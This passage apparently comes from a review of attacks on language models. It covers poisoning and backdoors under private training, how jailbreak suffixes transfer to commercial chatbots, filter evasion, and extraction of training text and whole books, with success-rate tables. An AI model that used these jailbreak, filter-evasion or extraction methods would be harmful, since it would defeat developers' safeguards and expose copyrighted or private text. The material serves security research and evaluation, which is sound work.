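| Documents changed | Largest factor | Bound on a one-in-a-million event, ignoring $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 3 | 20 | 20 in a million |
| 14 | 1.2 million | None |
| 250 | More than $10^{108}$ | None |

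A probability can't exceed 1, so the guarantee stops limiting the attacker long before 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor. That many might still fail against private training, but the proof no longer rules out success. Training on clean data may also gradually remove a backdoor, but that gives no bound. To limit the factor to 2.7 for 250 documents, the developer would need $\epsilon = 0.004$, which requires far more noise.

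The same arithmetic applies to secrets. If 50 documents contain the door code, the factor is $e^{50}$, so the guarantee works best after deduplication. The guarantee also depends on what the developer counts as one record, because a guarantee for single documents doesn't protect a person who appears in hundreds of them.

The standard method limits each example's influence during training. At every step, the trainer shortens any example's gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$, adds up the gradients for a batch of $B$ examples, and adds random noise:

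$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\big(1, C/\|g_i\|\big) + \sigma C z\Big),$$

where $z$ holds an independent standard normal number for each weight and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With $C = 1$, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ shrinks from length 5 to $(0.6, 0.8)$. This also removes the advantage of a poison with an unusually long gradient.

The noise makes the model worse. For a model with $d$ weights, the noise has a length of about $\sigma C \sqrt{d}/B$, while the average of the shortened gradients can't be longer than $C$. With a billion weights, $\sigma = 1$ and a batch of 1,000, the noise is about 32 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Much of the noise averages out over many steps, but keeping it no longer than $C$ at each step requires batches of about 32,000. With a fixed computing budget, larger batches mean fewer updates.

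The guarantee itself causes part of the loss of quality. If only one document in the training set states a fact, and a model trained without that document would almost never produce it, then a model with $\epsilon = 1$ will almost never produce it either. The bound applies equally to private facts, such as a door code, and to useful public ones, such as the opening hours of a small museum.

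## Transfer tests on commercial models

Companies keep the weights of their commercial chatbots secret, so an outside attacker who wants to use gradients has to compute a suffix on open-weight models and hope that it transfers.

### The 2023 test

Zou and colleagues prepared three suffixes for the best-known test of this kind. They computed two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B with different random seeds, and the third on those two models together with Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B, which are also open-weight chatbots. Each search used 25 requests and ran for 500 steps. The team also joined the three suffixes into one long one. They then sent 388 new requests to five commercial models, with these success rates in per cent:

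| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
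| Any of these four (ensemble) | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

(The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%.)

People usually quote the last row, which counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked, so the attacker had up to four tries. The best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. The joined suffix did worse on GPT-4 than the short ones because the model often failed to parse such a long string and replied with a request for clarification.

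The team set the GPT and Claude models to give the same reply every time, but sampled eight replies from PaLM-2 for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The ensemble figure of 66.0% therefore allows up to 32 replies per request. If all requests were equally easy, a success rate of 36.1% over eight replies would mean a rate of 5.4% per reply. Requests vary in difficulty, so the true rate per reply is between 5.4% and 36.1%.

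On Claude 2, the ensemble succeeded on about eight of the 388 requests.

Running the search for longer sometimes made transfer worse. In the run on four models, the loss fell steeply during the first half and success on the commercial models rose. In the second half the loss levelled off and transfer declined. Zou and his co-authors suspect overfitting, in which the search first finds features that affect many models, then exploits quirks of the four it is running on. If so, a better optimiser doesn't necessarily produce suffixes that transfer better, and an attacker can't tell when to stop without querying the target.

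A member of the team also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, for example by asking for a "tutorial" instead of "instructions", and nearly all of these requests then succeeded. The test doesn't show how many of the reworded requests would have succeeded without a suffix.

### Tests that found little transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether adversarial suffixes transfer to 13 open-weight models. They computed three suffixes on each of three sets of Vicuna and Guanaco models, and measured how much each suffix increased the rate of harmful replies over the plain request. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. The suffixes transferred to some extent to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B.

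The developers of the Gemma, Llama-2 and Starling models had trained them for safety using human feedback or preference optimisation. Many of the more vulnerable models had only been trained to imitate examples of good replies. Suffixes computed on one of the more robust models didn't reliably work on another, even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. But many of these suffixes had also failed on the model they were computed on, so their failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer. Suffixes computed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, increased that model's own harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average.

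Meade and his co-authors reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that most GCG runs fail to find a transferable suffix, and that suffixes optimised on one set of source models don't work on most other models. They don't rule out that transferable suffixes exist.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from which models were attacked. Meade and colleagues tested eight model families, three of which had preference-based safety training, and most of the failures they stress involve those three.

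The two teams also chose requests and scored replies differently. Meade's team chose a more varied set of requests from AdvBench, used Llama Guard as the judge, and subtracted the success rate of the plain request. When they went back to searching replies for refusal phrases and drew requests at random, their results on four open-weight models were close to the 2023 ones. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) also found that weak judges greatly overestimate transfer.

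The number of attempts matters at least as much. Suppose one suffix in twenty transfers well and the rest don't transfer at all. A team that computes three suffixes and averages their results will find no transfer 86% of the time. A team that computes 50 and reports the best one will find strong transfer 92% of the time. Both results would be correct, because the first team measured how a typical suffix performs and the second measured what a persistent attacker can achieve.

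This difference matters when judging later attacks that suppress refusals. An early version of *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* first examined 50 ordinary GCG suffixes, each computed on Llama-2 for a single request. The best suffix jailbroke Llama-2 on 92% of all requests, and one in the set worked on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5. The researchers then added a term to GCG's loss that targets the model's refusal mechanism, and reported transfer rates of 86% on GPT-3.5, 36% on GPT-4 and 22% on GPT-4o.

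The published version, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025), calls the attack IRIS and reports 76% for GPT-4o. The increase from 22% could come from a better attack, more attempts, different scoring or a change in the model under the same name. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also reports that suppressing refusals produces suffixes that transfer to black-box models, but *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes transfer between models as limited.

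### Imitation and similar representations

Zou and his co-authors suggested that GPT-3.5 was especially vulnerable because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and a distilled copy of it than between unrelated models. They proposed testing this by distilling other commercial models. In their paper, suffixes computed on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's replies had the highest average success on a group of black-box models. If the explanation is right, the improvement should be on Claude, but an average over several models doesn't show that it was.

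Angell and his co-authors ran a more direct test on open-weight models. They first needed a measure of how similarly two models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in a given model. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all these prompt–neighbour pairs in models $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

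If the models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43.

One study compared 20 models with between 500 million and 70 billion weights, using 33 ready-made jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. When they were less similar, the prediction was sometimes good and sometimes poor. High similarity therefore seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

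To increase the similarity, the team then trained Qwen-2.5-14B (the student) on the replies of Gemma-2-27B (the teacher) to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in Qwen's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. They did the same with two other pairs of models, and in all three cases the jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

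In the test with ready-made jailbreaks, the prompts and the teacher stayed the same. The training changed only which prompts counted as strong on the student, so results on the student now predicted better what would work on the teacher. If the training also made the student harder to jailbreak, fewer prompts would pass the threshold, and those might transfer better for that reason alone. In a second, more convincing test, Angell and colleagues computed new GCG suffixes on each student before and after the training, and the later suffixes transferred better in every comparison. Training the student on a third model's replies would show how much of this improvement depends on imitating the model under attack.

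One of Meade's results, however, shows that training one model to imitate another doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer from the first to the second, even when the two share their pre-training. His team fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, on replies written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy learned to refuse almost as reliably as the chat model, but GCG jailbroke it much more easily. The team tested suffixes from 21 source models, including the copy, on other models. Only suffixes computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself had a noticeable effect on that model, though the sample was small, with three suffixes per source.

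Similarity also can't explain why transfer can work better in one direction than the other, because it is the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes computed on Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than the reverse. Llama-3.2-1B is the harder of the two to jailbreak, and a suffix that succeeds there may have to push activations further from the refusal direction than Qwen requires. If so, an attacker would do best with a source model that is similar to the target and hard to jailbreak.

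### Models descended from the same weights

Many companies build a product by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which gives an attacker the weights of its direct ancestor. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, fine-tuned eight published chat models on five ordinary data sets each, including mathematics and programming exercises. They then attacked the 40 resulting models without querying them. A transferred prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both the published model and the fine-tuned one. The averages over all 40 models are:

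| Attack | Weights available to the attacker | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | The fine-tuned model's | 50% |
| GCG | The published ancestor's | 22% |
| IRIS | The published ancestor's | 27% |
| GCG, shared suffix | Llama-2-7B-Chat's and Vicuna-7B's | 13% |
| Requests in other languages | None | 17% |
| PGP (the paper's own method) | The published ancestor's, plus those of other models fine-tuned from it | 76% |

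Fine-tuning therefore cut GCG's success rate by more than half. Using other languages, which requires no gradient or source model, worked almost as well as transferring GCG suffixes from the ancestor. IRIS did only slightly better than GCG in this test, although its reported success rates on commercial models are high.

To isolate the effect of ancestry, Tan and colleagues computed GCG prompts on each published model and tried them on the descendants of all the others. Prompts from a model's own ancestor transferred markedly better than prompts from unrelated models. They needed this comparison because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, which would make the targets easier to attack with prompts from any source. Transfer also depended on the specific ancestor, not just the model family. The shared suffix from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B succeeded on 40% of requests to descendants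 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but on 0.6% of requests to descendants of the 13-billion-parameter version.

PGP makes more use of the published model. The attacker fine-tunes a few copies of it, records which jailbreaks still work on them, and trains a linear classifier to predict this from the published model's activations. For Llama-2-7B, classifiers that used the deeper layers were right about 75% of the time or more on a fine-tuned model they hadn't been trained on. The attacker then searches for a suffix that moves the activations in the direction the classifier uses to predict transfer.

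Most of PGP's advantage comes from this objective rather than from gradients. On descendants of Llama-2-7B, a gradient-based version succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 24% for ordinary GCG. A version without gradients, which made random edits and kept the best results, reached 70%. The random version can start from handwritten suffixes, which may account for some of its lead. PGP prompts from unrelated models also often worked more than 60% of the time, so a common ancestor helps but isn't essential.

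This explanation doesn't fully account for the results of a defence in the same paper. Tan's team rearranged and rescaled a model's weights without changing its output for any input, then fine-tuned it. PGP's success on descendants of Llama-2-7B fell from 70% to 18%. Before fine-tuning, the altered model must respond to any prompt exactly as the public one does, so the changes to the weights can't block a jailbreak by themselves. They must have altered the effect of the fine-tuning. But the team also reports that changing the learning rate or the length of fine-tuning made little difference to PGP, so the size of the drop remains unexplained.

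### Results on newer models

The commercial models in the 2023 test are long out of date. Huang's team reported IRIS transfer rates for several later ones:

| Model | Success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 76% |
| o1-preview | 48% |
| o1-mini | 54% |
| o3-mini | 66% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 90% |

The last four are reasoning models. OpenAI's three were harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's was easier, so reasoning alone doesn't prevent transfer.

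The newest models in the table date from early 2025. None of the transfer studies described here tested a commercial model released in 2026, so their success rates can't be applied to current systems. Nasr and his co-authors attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 by using a language model to improve prompts through repeated queries. They didn't use suffixes computed on another model, so their result doesn't measure transfer.

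A developer is in the best position to measure transfer to a current model, because it can run the same suffixes with its filters on and off, on a version it knows hasn't changed. For the result to be comparable with others, the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model's release) would need to list the source models, the number of suffixes tried and the method used to judge the replies.

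### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders who test a commercial model see only the reply, which may have been affected by a separate filter. In 2023, Claude's chat interface appeared to screen requests before they reached the model, although Anthropic's API did not. Zou and his co-authors thought the screening might have lowered their success rate. In one example, they got past the apparent filter by first playing a word game with Claude 2 that replaced key terms in the request. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that it is vulnerable but protected by a filter that attackers can evade.

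Companies can also change a model or its filters without announcing it. Zou's team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing, and expected the examples printed in their paper to stop working. If one of those suffixes fails today, the company may have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that string. Testing newly computed suffixes would help show which. Meade and his co-authors did not draw firm conclusions from their own results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because of these hidden changes and unknown filters.

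Published results also cover only some of the attacks that researchers try. A team that gets no transfer may never write a paper, and one that succeeds may report only its best suffix. Suppose 50 suffixes all have a true success rate of 20%, and a team tries each of them on the same 25 requests. The best one will typically succeed on about 40% of those requests by luck. Testing that suffix again on new requests would remove this error, but readers would still need to know about the other 49 to judge how much work the attack takes.

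## Training text recovered from commercial models

Researchers have extracted training text from commercial models without first computing prompts on other models. In the best-known cases, they used ordinary queries to make a model write a large amount of text, then worked out which parts were copied from its training data.

### Sampling GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had published the weights, but the team used only the model's outputs and probabilities. GPT-2's average loss on its 40 gigabytes of training text was only about 10% lower than on new text. A model can memorise a small number of passages with little effect on this average, but many people took small gaps like this as a sign that large models memorise very little.

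The attack had three stages:

1. Generate a large and varied set of samples, using three ways of prompting and sampling.
2. Rank the samples by six different signs of memorisation, and pick 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations.
3. Search for the candidates on the web, then ask GPT-2's creators to check them against the training data.

A high probability alone is a poor sign of memorisation, because models also give high probabilities to dull text such as a repeated phrase. The ranking therefore favours text that is much more predictable to GPT-2 than another measure would suggest. Suppose GPT-2 has an average loss of 1 per token on two samples, while a second model has a loss of 1.2 on the first and 5 on the second. The first sample is probably just predictable, but the second might be a postal address, which is easy to predict only for a model trained on it. Other scores used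 the text's compressed size or checked whether the text became less probable in lower case.

Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 candidate passages generated by GPT-2 and found that more than 600 were exact copies of training text. With the best combination of sampling and ranking methods, 67% of the candidates were copies. One sample contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, and some of the copied passages each appeared in only one training document. They also found a memorised passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published from GPT-3, a later model, so a model can leak training text even when nobody is attacking it.

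Al Sahili and colleagues ranked continuations of a single known prefix and found that elaborate scores improved little on plain probability. Such scores probably matter more when the candidates are unrelated texts, some much more predictable than others.

### Why early attacks seemed to find so little

The six hundred passages recovered from GPT-2 are a tiny part of its training data. When earlier studies prompted models with the beginnings of training passages, many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, considered two explanations for the gap. Models might reproduce much less training text when the prompt contains none, or they might reproduce plenty that nobody could identify.

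Researchers attacked nine open-weight models whose training data was public. They prompted each model with five-token snippets of Wikipedia until it had written a billion tokens, then searched the whole training set for every 50-token string in the output. A suffix array, which is a sorted index of every position in a text, made this search fast enough. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was copied from the training data, and each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings from it. This simple attack had been working much better than manual checks could show.

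These counts still don't measure how much a model has memorised in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking $N$ fish, later catching $K$ fish and counting the $L$ marked ones among them. The estimate is $NK/L$. This method assumes every fish is equally easy to catch, but models produce some memorised passages far more often than others. Suppose half of a model's copied output comes from 100 common passages and half from 10,000 rare ones. Two samples of 200 copies each would give an estimate of about 500 passages, when there are 10,100.

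Nasr and colleagues instead used a Good–Turing estimator, which uses the number of items seen exactly once to predict how often new ones will appear. It also gave low estimates when the sample was small. Given the first billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B's output, it predicted about 3.6 million distinct strings, but the team later extracted over 30 million by generating 500 times as much text.

### ChatGPT and the repetition attack

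The same kind of attack seemed to fail on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model produced almost no training text and appeared to be 50 times more private than any earlier model. Nasr and colleagues suspected that chat training was hiding the memorised text. Chat training teaches a model to reply to the text it is given instead of continuing it.

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it stop writing like a chatbot. After repeating the word for a while, it began producing miscellaneous web-like text, as a model without chat training would. Some of this text was copied from the training data, and ChatGPT copied training data 150 times as often as when it behaved normally.

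OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team merged several public web collections into a nine-terabyte reference set and searched that. They required a match of at least 50 tokens. They had found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, except direct quotations, in news articles newer than the largest public training sets, and they doubled that length to be safe. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 training examples. They estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as many.

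The team discovered the flaw in July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They didn't get the attack to work on any other commercial model they tested, and by 2026 researchers were describing it as an attack on earlier versions of ChatGPT. Blocking requests for endless repetition doesn't remove memorised text from the weights. According to Ko and colleagues, Nasr's team later showed that fine-tuning can also make commercial models reproduce training text, even when the fine-tuning data is public.

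### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, took 200 books and 14 models and measured how much of each book a model had memorised, which extracting thousands of scattered passages doesn't show. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. The team picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

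The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly. This takes one run of the model per window and no repeated sampling. They counted the second 50 tokens as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token.

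To summarise a book, they computed its coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one continuation with a probability of $\tau$ or more:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\,\Big|\bigcup_{z:\; p_z \ge \tau} \text{span}(z)\Big|.$$

$L$ is the length of the book in characters, $p_z$ is the probability of the continuation in window $z$, and $\text{span}(z)$ is the set of characters it covers. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

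| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on Books3, but for most of the 200 books, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was below 2% even at the lowest threshold. A model therefore doesn't necessarily memorise a book in its training data. Averages are misleading here too, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*.

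Measuring coverage requires the tester to supply text from all through the book, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone without the book could obtain it this way. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run. They gave the model six tokens of the first sentence and used beam search to extend the text 50 tokens at a time. Their only other input was the next chapter heading, which they inserted whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The result was almost identical to the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. This version of Llama had no chat training, so there were no safeguards to bypass.

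### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the text of books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply matched the book's next words closely enough, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

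Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used a simple jailbreak that makes random changes to the instruction until one version works. This random search uses no gradients. The team also adjusted settings such as reply length, partly to avoid output filters.

To score the results, they looked for passages that matched the book in the right order. They joined matching stretches separated by only a few words, then discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The share of the book recovered is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the length of the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

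| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Share recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of three other books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But *Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. Although the team had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

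The figures also don't rank the models by how much they memorise, because each comes from a single run and the team tuned the settings separately for each model. GPT-4.1's 4.0% partly reflects its refusal to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, but they had to supply the first sentence of every chapter.

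Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results in September 2025. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The experiments don't show how well it would work on the models that have replaced them.

### What a match proves

Researchers without access to the training data have to argue that a match is too long to be a coincidence. This argument is strong for the commercial models. A prompt containing a sentence or two of a novel can't supply the next several thousand words, so those words must have come from the weights. Using such a prompt also avoids a problem with optimised prompts, which might carry some of the text in coded form.

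Cooper and colleagues tested the argument on books published after the Llama models' training. In the example they describe most fully, no continuation had a probability as high as $10^{-15}$, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Their threshold for extraction was $10^{-3}$. Ahmed and colleagues had a weaker control for the commercial models. They tried one novel published in July 2025, and none of the models could continue its opening. But the models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel from Books3, so a failure at this stage could mean either that the book wasn't in the training data or that the models didn't memorise it.

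A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not where the developer got it. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. They could still extract four short passages of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including one from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably learned these from websites. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing lines widely quoted online. Recovering a famous passage is therefore poor evidence that a developer trained on the whole book. Recovering nearly all of a book is much better evidence, though the developer could still have got it from somewhere other than Books3.

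The need for a reference text also biases what researchers find. Nasr's team could recognise only text in its nine terabytes of public web data, and Ahmed's team only the books it had chosen. If ChatGPT had also produced private emails, the researchers would have counted them as new writing. Published counts are therefore least informative about private text, whose exposure would do the most harm.

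Failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised it. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts didn't have this effect on text the model had never seen.

### Extraction as evidence in court

In copyright cases, this research bears on whether a model's outputs copy a work and whether the model itself contains a copy. Ahmed and colleagues report that the first two US rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2025, found that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had produced no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books, so these rulings don't settle how a court would treat evidence like the *Harry Potter* results.

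GEMA, a music rights society, sued OpenAI in a German court. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the extracted text and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when they wrote in January 2026.

The measurements help both sides in copyright lawsuits. Cooper and colleagues, who include several law professors, argue that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter* because it contains so much of the book's text. If a court agreed and rejected a fair-use defence, every download of the weights could count as distributing a copy. But the same model had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, and the amount it memorised varied even between books by the same author. This makes it hard for authors to sue as a group, since a class action requires its members to share a common injury.

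The effort needed to extract the text may also affect who is responsible. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce the text than when a user has to run hundreds or thousands of them. By that standard, the case would be stronger against the developers of Gemini and Grok, which complied directly, than against OpenAI, because jailbreaking GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts. Few people would go to this trouble just to read a novel, since "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book", as Cooper and colleagues note.

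### What gradients might add

Ko and colleagues directly compared extraction with and without gradients on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model. Prompts optimised with gradients released training text about twice as often as random tokens did, and over 100 times as often as requests for repetition. Yet an attack similar to the repetition requests had recovered thousands of passages from ChatGPT. Handwritten extraction methods can depend on quirks of one model, so the advantage of gradients on Llama doesn't predict their advantage on a commercial chatbot.

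Ko and colleagues didn't test commercial models, and they acknowledge that their attack is of limited use there because it needs the model's weights. For services that allow fine-tuning, they suggest training the model on mismatched questions and answers, then prompting it with random tokens. This version wouldn't need an optimised prompt, which had added very little to the effect of fine-tuning on Llama 2 Chat 70B.

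Using gradients to search for prompts would add little for a book like *Harry Potter*, which Llama 3.1 70B can write out from six tokens. It might help more with *Beloved*, much of which the same model reproduces only after a long stretch of the original text. A researcher could test whether a short optimised prompt also makes the model produce these passages. As a control, they could run the same search on a model that was not trained on the book. Only the developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, could run this test on a commercial model.
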